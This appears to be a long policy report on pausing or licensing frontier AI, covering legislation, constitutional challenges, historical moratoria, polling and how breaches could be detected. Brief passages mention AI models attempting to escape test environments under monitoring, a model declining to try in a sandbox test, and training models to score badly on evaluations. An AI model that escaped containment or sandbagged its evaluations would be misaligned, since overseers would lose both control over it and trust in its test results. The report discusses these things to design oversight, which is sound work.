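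The share is also easy to manipulate. Suppose a company counts 100 research tasks, of which AI leads 26. If managers divide each of the other 74 in two, AI leads 26 of 174, or 15%, although nobody has changed how they work. Staff could also write longer instructions at the start of each task and claim to have led it. Counting hours instead of tasks would not solve the problem, because AI's hours fall as it gets faster. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a regulator would have to check those models as well as the tasks.

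| Measure | What an auditor could inspect | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI leads | A random sample of tasks | Divide up human tasks; add token human instructions |
| Rate of improvement in capabilities | Scores on secret tests | Hold back the best model; train it to score badly |
| Computing spent on capability research | Data-centre records | Label capability experiments as safety work |
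| Delay before a new model assists research | Records of who used which model | Divide one large upgrade into many; pass its work through an older model |

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposed a more flexible limit. Each company would work out how fast it could safely improve its models under its current procedures, and promise not to go faster unless it would otherwise fall behind a clearly less careful rival. A law covering every domestic company would make that exception less necessary, but someone would still have to calculate the safe speed. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants to keep AI progress slow enough for people to stay in control, does not know a good way to set such a cap, according to Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism*.

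Supporters disagree on whether the limit should be below today's speed. Dean Ball, who signed a public letter in favour of pacing, wants a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", as quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Such a limit would take effect only if progress accelerated sharply.

For now, the share of AI-led research is more useful as a warning than as a legal limit. A jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is a good reason to send in auditors, even if the true figure is 15% or 40%. A binding limit should be based on computing and access records, which outsiders can check against machines and user accounts.

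### How the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would work

"Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote on the night Amodei published his outline, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The bill from Sanders and Casar would work in stages:

1. *Freeze.* Developers stop work on advanced models. The imagined developer cannot begin training its third model.
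2. *New department.* The government sets up a cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers.
3. *Rules.* The agency writes safety rules and creates a process for reviewing models. Only then does the freeze end.
4. *Plans.* A developer files its plans with the agency before it begins developing a covered model.
5. *Approval.* The agency monitors the model throughout, supervises the removal of dangerous abilities, and has to approve the model before release.
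6. *Penalties.* A company that breaks the rules faces the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, and individuals face up to 20 years in prison.

The ban on superintelligence is separate and permanent. If a developer built one anyway, the agency would supervise its destruction.

The freeze ends when the agency is "up and running" and has its rules and review process, whatever has been discovered about safety by then. The bill sets no date for this, and it could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later. It had no confirmed director until July 2013 because Senate Republicans refused to confirm one unless Congress changed the bureau's structure. Its main rule requiring lenders to check whether borrowers could repay a mortgage took effect in January 2014, three and a half years after the law.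 If Sanders and Casar's bill passed in January 2027 and the new agency took as long, the freeze would last until the middle of 2030.

The delay would also change who benefits from obstruction. Opponents of the consumer bureau could weaken regulation by leaving the bureau without a director. Under this bill, senators who wanted a longer freeze could get one by refusing to confirm a secretary. AI companies would want the agency to open as soon as possible, even with too few staff and weak rules. An administration that opposed the freeze could end it by publishing minimal rules.

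A long freeze could obstruct safety work, because developers often retrain a model to correct dangerous behaviour. The bill makes the agency responsible for supervising the removal of dangerous abilities, but that supervision could not begin until the agency was set up. If the freeze covered all changes to a large model, a developer that found a serious flaw might have to withdraw the model because repairing it would be illegal. Congress could avoid this by exempting repairs that do not make a model more capable, and by letting an existing body approve them until the agency is set up.

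### Two moratoria in biology

Some biological research has twice been paused until there were rules for it. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In 2014, the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research, which can involve making viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

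| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Two kinds of experiment, worldwide and voluntary | New federal funding for work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| Length | 7 months, July 1974 to February 1975 | 38 months, October 2014 to December 2017 |
| What ended it | Scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed on safety precautions | The health department adopted a review process for risky projects |
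| Lasting result | Federal guidelines in 1976, which officials later relaxed | Officials reviewed only a few projects |

Berg's group had called for an international meeting to be held early in 1975, so everyone knew when the scientists would reconsider the pause. At the meeting, in Asilomar, they matched precautions to the danger of each experiment, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Researchers then resumed most of the work, and drug companies were selling human insulin from engineered bacteria by the early 1980s. No known disaster followed, but nobody can tell how much the precautions contributed, since the original danger may have been small.

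The gain-of-function pause had no end date and lasted more than five times as long. It first affected 21 projects, but officials later exempted ten. Privately funded and foreign laboratories could continue the research. After three years, officials had a procedure but had not settled which experiments were too dangerous to do. People still dispute whether US-funded work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan should have fallen within the pause, and President Trump ordered a new halt to dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025.

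Both pauses ended when rules were ready, as the Sanders and Casar freeze would. The comparison supports a narrow pause with a date for reconsidering it. But Berg asked a small community of scientists to put off experiments, while AI companies would give up billions of dollars in revenue. The government could stop the virus research by withholding grants, but that would not affect companies that raise their own money.

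### Whether progress would jump afterwards

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argued for developing powerful AI sooner, partly because fewer spare chips would then be available to speed up progress suddenly. A pause could also lead to a sudden acceleration, because companies would keep buying chips and collecting ideas, then use them all at once when it ended.

The size of the jump depends on how much progress continues during the pause. If the training compute of the largest models grows 4.5-fold a year and better algorithms double its value every eight months, effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows 4.5 × 2.83, or about 12.7-fold, a year. Let *k* be the share of this progress that continues. After a one-year pause, the first new model could use 12.7^*k* times the effective compute of the last one, and the pause would have delayed progress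 by 1 − *k* years.

| Progress that continues during a one-year pause | Jump in effective compute afterwards | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 12.7 times | None |
| Half | 3.6 times | 6 months |
| None | No jump | 12 months |

A pause that allows a large jump therefore gains little time. Anthropic's delay is an extreme case, because Lifland's estimate implies that about 94% of progress continues during it.

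The jump would not take AI beyond the level it would have reached without a pause, but it would skip the intermediate models, each of which could have taught researchers about the dangers of the next. For a one-year pause, this loss seems tolerable, because the industry has already taken larger steps without pausing. GPT-4, for example, used nearly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. After a pause of three and a half years, the jump would be about 86 times if half of progress continued during the pause and more than 7,000 times if all of it did. The higher figure is unrealistic, since companies would probably not keep buying training chips at the old rate if they could not train, but the lower one is still large.

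In late 1958, for example, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began a moratorium on nuclear testing that stopped the tests but allowed preparations to continue. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, it carried out dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

One remedy is to restrict research as well as training, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in a plan for an international halt. Another is to limit how much effective compute can increase from one model to the next after the pause. If each new model could use at most three times as much as the last, with safety tests in between, a company would need three steps to use up a 12.7-fold backlog and five to use up an 86-fold one. The objection is a good reason to plan the restart and a strong reason not to limit a pause to pretraining.

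### Three ways to end a pause

Some proposals would end a pause only when AI is safe. The 2025 statement on superintelligence asks for scientific consensus and public support, while Scher and colleagues would wait until development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Neither condition tells an official what to check. Three possible clauses would be more definite:

- *Institutions.* "The moratorium ends when the secretary has taken office, the safety rules are in force, and the department employs 200 technical staff."
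- *Evidence.* "The moratorium ends for a developer when its most capable model has made 3,000 genuine attempts to escape a test environment and the developer's monitor has caught every one."
- *Date.* "The moratorium ends after 12 months. Congress may extend it by up to six months at a time."

The figure is 3,000 because a monitor that missed one attempt in 1,000 would have about a 95% chance of missing at least one in 3,000. A perfect record is therefore good evidence that the true miss rate is lower. The clause requires genuine attempts because a model can refuse to try, as Claude Mythos 5.2 often did in AISI's sandbox test.

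| | Institutions | Evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The pause continues | The pause continues | The pause ends |
| Who could prolong it | Senators who block the secretary | Evaluators who set harder tests | A majority in Congress |
| Who could end it too early | A secretary who writes weak rules | A developer that trains its model for the test | Anyone able to block an extension |
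| What the public learns about safety | Very little | Whether containment works in the test | Nothing |

Only the evidence clause rewards developers for making their systems safer. But a monitor that passes today's test may miss the methods of a more capable model. The date clause gives no assurance of safety, but it prevents a temporary measure from becoming permanent through neglect. The institutions clause guarantees that there will be a regulator, but not that its rules will be good.

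Combining these measures would work better than using any of them alone. The full halt would end after 12 months unless Congress extended it, and each developer could then train a model with up to three times the effective compute of its last one. The developer would have to pass the escape test before going further, and again before every later step. An existing government testing body could run the tests, so the restart would not depend on a new department. The limit on each step would remain even if Congress failed to agree on an extension.

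## Legal limits and the votes a law would need

A company that lost a year of training to a moratorium would probably sue, as would a developer denied a licence. They could argue that the law restricts speech, takes property without payment, is too vague to obey, or gives an agency too much power. The Supreme Court has not ruled on how any of these objections applies to frontier models, so lawmakers have to reason from older cases. They also need a bill that can pass a divided government.

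### Free speech

The First Amendment bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech". If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply *strict scrutiny*. The government has to show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and it usually loses. If the law has another purpose and restricts speech only as a side effect, courts apply *intermediate scrutiny*, under which the law must serve an important purpose and burden little more speech than necessary.

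The closest precedents concern software. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required a licence. A federal court in California held that source code, the text programmers write and read, is speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, so the ruling does not bind other courts. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court also protected source code but told judges to consider what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function.

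*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write and discuss, but not a model's parameters, because they instruct a machine and don't express ideas to a reader. A Lawfare essay argues instead that language models have a clear claim to count as pure speech, which would subject restrictions on them to strict scrutiny. AEI's *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* quotes John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who sees a "good (though untested)" argument for a right to train models on lawfully acquired data. If courts accepted that argument, a pause on training would itself restrict speech.

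Courts have also not settled whether the First Amendment protects a model's output. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's death, declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person writes with a model's help, without treating the model as a speaker with its own rights. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that most current proposals to regulate outputs, such as banning AI companions for minors, would fail strict scrutiny.

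*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) suggests how the Supreme Court might treat a pause. Congress had banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech, but applied intermediate scrutiny because it did not target particular content, and unanimously upheld it on national security grounds. A pause based on training compute would also apply regardless of what a model says. It would be open to challenge because it would stop harmless models along with dangerous ones, though an end date would make it easier to defend.

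A licence is narrower because it blocks only models that fail its tests. But while some tests measure conduct, such as whether an agent breaks into computers, others may depend on what a model says, such as whether a chatbot explains how to make a pathogen. The government might still win a legal challenge to tests of speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting terrorist groups, even with training and advice.

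A licence can also be a *prior restraint*, a rule that people need permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, go to a judge promptly and bear the burden of proof. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a licence for AI models if it had procedural safeguards. Congress can write such safeguards into the law, so whether a licence or a pause violates free speech depends on how the law is drafted.

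The First Amendment is a serious obstacle to any law that would stop researchers from publishing their findings. Mark and Scher note that the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. It is less clear whether the First Amendment would block a ban on publishing open-weight models. The digital rights group EFF, which fought encryption rules in the 1990s, opposes export controls on language models on the principle that "code is speech".

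Even disclosure laws can restrict speech, because they make a company publish something. According to Lawfare, the outcome of a legal challenge can depend on the level of scrutiny the court applies, which is at issue in a case against California's AB 2013, a law on disclosing training data. Courts are usually more lenient about requirements to state plain facts than about requirements to state opinions, so a duty to publish test results is legally safer than a duty to take a position on a disputed risk.

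Companies may also find it hard to overturn a whole statute. America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) notes that in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent challenges to two social media laws back to lower courts because the plaintiffs had attacked the laws in general instead of particular uses of them. A developer is more likely to win an exception for its own model.

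### Property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. A developer could argue that a pause in effect takes a training cluster worth billions of dollars. But in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Courts instead weigh the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the rule. A developer could still use its chips to run existing models for customers, which would reduce its loss, and companies whose leaders have asked for regulation would have difficulty arguing that they did not expect it.

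The objection is therefore weak against a one-year pause. It would be stronger against the freeze in Sanders and Casar's bill, which could last three and a half years, because the court suggested that moratoria longer than a year might deserve special scepticism. Even if a company won, it would normally get compensation, and the law would stay in force.

A licence is safer still, but its rules need careful drafting. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms, and embedded evaluators would also enter private property. But the court made an exception for health and safety inspections that the government requires in return for a permit, so Congress would be wise to make the evaluators' access a condition of the licence.

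### Vague criminal laws

A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes posing a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how dangerous it was.

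Sanders and Casar's ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence requires a similar guess, and someone who guesses wrong could spend 20 years in prison. Even summaries of the bill differ, with Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) treating the ability to accelerate AI research as part of the definition of superintelligence and Reason describing it as a precursor. A judge could save the ban by reading it narrowly, but the current wording's vagueness is a serious obstacle.

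Vagueness is only a drafting problem for a pause. A developer can calculate whether a training run will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, but Congress would have to make clear whether the pause also covers further training of an existing model. The vagueness objection is weak against a licence. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court explained that economic rules can be less precise, partly because a business may be able to ask the regulator what they mean. A developer applying for a licence would get that answer before risking a penalty.

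### How much Congress can leave to an agency

Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for failing this test since 1935, and it rejected another such challenge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A secretary could therefore probably adjust a compute threshold every year, as long as Congress stated the threshold's purpose in the statute.

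Two other recent decisions matter more to how Congress should write the law:

- *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of great economic and political importance. An agency could not easily find authority for an AI pause in an old statute, but a new one could grant it expressly.
- *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the rule that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. If Congress leaves "superintelligence" unclear, judges will decide what it means. Congress can instead expressly authorize the agency to define it within stated limits.

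The delegation objection is therefore weak against a new statute that says plainly what the agency may do. Mark and Scher worry more about delay. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them, and developers may release several models in that time. Congress could write the first thresholds into the statute and allow temporary rules while the agency prepares permanent ones.

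| Objection | Licence | Pause | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech | Drafting problem | Drafting problem | Test what models do, and guarantee a quick court decision |
| Taking of property | Weak | Weak for a year, stronger for a long freeze | Set an end date; tie evaluators' access to a licence |
| Vagueness | Weak | Drafting problem | Use a number, and define which training counts |
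| Delegation | Weak under a new statute | Weak under a new statute, serious under an old one | State the agency's powers and the purpose of each threshold |

### What the government can do without a new law

In September President Trump said that existing authorities were adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The government has considerable power over companies' products, as the June export order affecting Anthropic showed, but much less over training inside the United States.

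The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president give government orders priority and collect information from industry. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the act to make developers report large training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but another president could restore the reporting requirement without Congress. The act's main purpose, however, is to help the government obtain goods it needs. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to obtain Anthropic's models without the company's restrictions on their use. A president who used the act to stop training would face the objection from *West Virginia v. EPA*.

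Emergency powers have a similar limit. Sanders has called AI a national emergency, but only the president can declare one under the National Emergencies Act. The main economic emergency law requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that it did not authorize Trump's tariffs, so the Court is unlikely to find that it authorizes a domestic moratorium on AI training.

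The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and Axios reported that the commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. If a company has lied about its safeguards, the commission can seek an order requiring it to change its conduct. The commission has also made companies delete models, including in a 2021 settlement with the photo app Everalbum, which had trained facial recognition on users' pictures. But a company that publishes the dangers of its model has not deceived anyone about them. To call the model unfair, the commission would have to show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, which is difficult if the company has not released it.

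Officials can also pressure companies in ways no statute describes. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that Trump's "voluntary" review of models amounts to licensing in practice. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) describes how officials have used executive orders, purchasing rules and the Federal Trade Commission to influence the values that models express. Dictating those values raises a greater First Amendment problem than testing whether a model can hack. But a company that depends on federal goodwill may comply rather than go to court, so a statute with clear limits would protect developers as well as the public.

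### Whether states may write their own rules

Pre-emption means a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a broad moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*. Supporters had already cut the moratorium from ten years to five and tied it to broadband funding.

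The June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan was narrower. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The block would have ended three years after enactment, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office. States could still have regulated how people use AI, applied general laws such as those against fraud, and let victims sue under common law.

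One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The conservative Republican Chip Roy called pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

In July the two sponsors narrowed the Frontier Act's pre-emption of state law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a clause barring states from imposing new obligations on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. A state licensing requirement or pause would seem to fall outside those areas, although a developer could argue that it conflicted with the federal scheme.

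Since the election, Trahan has been reworking the bill so that it would displace only weaker state laws, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Federal rules would then be a minimum that states could exceed. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | A stricter state audit law |
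|---|---|---|
| June draft | Laws specifically about developing models, for three years | Blocked |
| Frontier Act, July | Laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Blocked |
| Trahan's reported revision | Less stringent laws | Allowed |

The case for one national rule is that a model trained in one state serves customers in all of them. Fifty audit systems could take engineers away from safety work without making anyone safer, and one state's mistake could affect the whole country. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues on practical grounds that Congress finds it easier to limit state interference with interstate commerce than to agree on a full programme of its own, and that it can set such limits temporarily while it decides on a replacement.

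But Congress could also remove the state rules and then fail to replace them. The patchwork of state rules is only a modest problem so far, because the three state laws are very similar. States have also exposed mistakes that Congress can now avoid. California, for example, did not require anyone to report the attack on Hugging Face. The argument for uniform rules would be much stronger if states adopted conflicting tests, or if one of them tried to pause development for the whole country.

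Congress could prevent a gap in oversight by delaying pre-emption of state laws until the federal rules are working. If the Frontier Act passed in January 2027 and displaced state laws at once, two years could pass before the first independent evaluator's report. Keeping state duties in force until then would also give companies a reason to help the federal system start on time.

### The new Congress

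Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November. By December 3 they had won 260 of the 435 House seats, with two Louisiana runoffs still to come, and they will control 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. The new Congress meets on January 3, 2027.

A majority can pass a bill in the House, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote. A bill the president vetoes becomes law only if two thirds of those voting in each chamber support it. The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat supports the bill.

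| Hurdle | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| Overcome a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

Four Republican senators might support a law on testing or audits. Winning eleven would be much harder, but may be necessary because Trump could veto the law. The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) reports that Trump said before the election he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, although he later said he might cooperate on healthcare. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto threat as an opportunity to pass lighter rules.

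Supporters could attach AI rules to a bill that the president wants. Lau and colleagues report that in November lawmakers from both parties tried to add chip export controls to the annual defence bill. The president must sign or veto such a bill as a whole. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 and Congress overrode him, so even this method may require a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

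The best evidence of what Republicans might accept comes from negotiations among John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would have created a "duty of care" requiring developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof of reasonable precautions, and sent in government auditors, before any harm occurred. The negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court, and planned to override some state laws.

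By September 29 the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz was frustrated and thought any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. In November he still hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January, but their support could bring the four Republican votes that Democrats need.

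Bills that have not passed expire when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Sanders plans to reintroduce his in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. His bill has new allies, including Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, who also wants to ban recursive self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, reportedly plans a separate bill that would prohibit models capable of it until safeguards are in place. But Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers have not agreed on pre-emption or even on whether to create a Senate committee for AI. A freeze followed by a permanent ban would need votes from many of the same Republicans as an audit law, and they would have to accept much stricter rules.

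### What voters want

Polls show strong support for regulating AI, but support for a pause depends more on how the pollster asks. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". Those respondents might want a moratorium, a waiting period or only better testing. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That question combined two issues, so it also counted people mainly worried about electricity bills.

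In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of Americans were more concerned that the government would "not go far enough" in regulating AI, while 21% were more concerned that it would go too far. In 2025 Gallup found that 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Neither question was about a halt.

A 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 70% of American adults wanted AI regulation similar to the Food and Drug Administration's, while 51% supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed one. In April 2023, YouGov found 69% support for "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", after telling people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one. Rethink Priorities used more neutral wording, which probably explains part of the difference.

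People react more strongly to superintelligence. In a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was "proven safe and controllable", or should never build it. Many of them might still accept continued work on less capable models, so the result is better evidence of support for limiting superintelligence than for stopping the next training run.

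A new group called Irreplaceable wants to turn public concern into support for halting all frontier AI development. The Associated Press reports that its campaign, launched in December with a budget of at least $1 million, is modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. That movement won most of the statewide votes it contested in 1982, and the House passed a non-binding freeze resolution the following year. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected it, and the United States never adopted the freeze.

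## Detecting breaches and enforcing the law

A limit on training does little to restrain a company that thinks it can break the limit unnoticed. Large breaches are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors have much less evidence if the breach is small or consists of research rather than a training run.

### Chips and days

The length of a training run is the total number of operations divided by the number the chips do each day. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a yardstick, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second at about 40% of its top speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips do about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day and reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. A thousand chips take about 290 days.

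The larger site draws about 10 megawatts (MW). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably spot data centres above this size, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

An easily hidden training run on H100s would be barely worth doing. It would take 290 days, and Epoch AI estimates that runs become uneconomic after about nine months, which is slightly shorter.

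Newer chips remove much of this protection. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the H100 brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026. Nvidia puts the training speed of its newer GB300 chip at about 1.65 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly four times the speed assumed above, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records*. The table assumes that each GB300 draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. For Colossus 2, one of the largest AI data centres, the table uses Epoch AI's projection of computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s.

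| Hardware | Power | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 GB300s | 2 MW | 70 days | 23 months |
| 5,000 GB300s | 10 MW | 14 days | 140 days |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 6 hours | 2.6 days |

A developer could now cross the EU's threshold in two weeks at a site about as small as satellites can reliably find. Much larger sites, such as Colossus 2 and the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, are impossible to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the New Carlisle site at about 1,037 MW, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. But a run that crosses the threshold might take only an afternoon at a site that large, so an inspector could know all about the site and still miss the breach.

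The largest training runs are still easy to notice. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the largest known run, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That would take 10,000 H100 chips four years, or the entire Colossus 2 data center 13 days.

### Evidence from outside the company

Chip sales records show who bought the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A cluster of 1,000 chips is about one 20,000th of the world's stock, so sales records cannot rule out a small hidden site. The records are more useful for tracking new chips, because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need and one company, TSMC, does most of the final packaging.

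Cloud companies hold better evidence of how people use chips, because their billing records show who rented how many and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this kind of monitoring as ready to use now. According to Epoch AI, the five leading AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a regulator that looked only at them would probably miss most of it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71%. A duty to keep and share records would therefore reach most of the world's AI chips through these five companies, although a customer could still divide a run among several providers.

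Electricity use can show whether chips are training an AI model. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so a site's power use rises and falls regularly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter outside the operator's control that detects this pattern. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the simulated operator tried to hide the training, the meter still detected at least 87% of runs over a full day. Small-scale tests suggested that hiding training this way would require about two to four times as much computing.

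The meters' false-alarm rate was 0.1% over a full day. A regulator using them at all 99 sites in Epoch AI's July database would get a false alarm about every ten days, which a few inspectors could handle. But other machinery with a similar rhythm can trigger the alarm, and the researchers had no readings from a real data centre.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used real hardware, though only one chip. They clamped a probe around its power cables, and from five seconds of readings their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. An inspector would have to enter the building to fit such a probe.

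### Research that looks like customer service

The New Indian Express argues that an outside observer cannot tell whether a data centre is training a new model or suggesting recipes to customers. The power experiments suggest that this is too pessimistic about training, but it is right about AI agents that do research. When an agent designs an experiment and writes the code, the data centre is running a finished model, just as it does when a chatbot answers a customer, so even a perfect training detector would not detect the research.

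A company also has plenty of computing power it could divert to research. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and it split its computing about evenly that year between research and serving customers. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice if it moved 1% of the customers' half to research, but that 1% equals about 8,700 H100s, far more than many research ideas need. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers could have worked out about half the innovations behind two leading models with fewer than eight H100s, although testing an idea at full scale takes many more.

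A rule on large training runs does not cover most AI research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, examined three companies and found that final runs took only 10% to 23% of each company's spending on computing for research and development. Lawmakers who want to limit AI self-improvement therefore have to give inspectors access inside the companies.

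### Evidence from inside the company

To enforce a waiting period like the one Amodei proposes, an inspector has to know which model the researchers used and what they used it on. The company's access logs record this. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to hand over a system's code and training data on request, according to the bill text on Congress.wiki. But a company can alter its records, or lose them by accident, as OpenAI lost its agents' early messages. A law would need to make companies keep their logs for a set period and store a copy that their own engineers cannot change.

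*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a partial check on those logs by recording the data that passes between a cluster and the outside world. This could expose a false account of what a declared cluster did, but it would not find a cluster the company had never declared.

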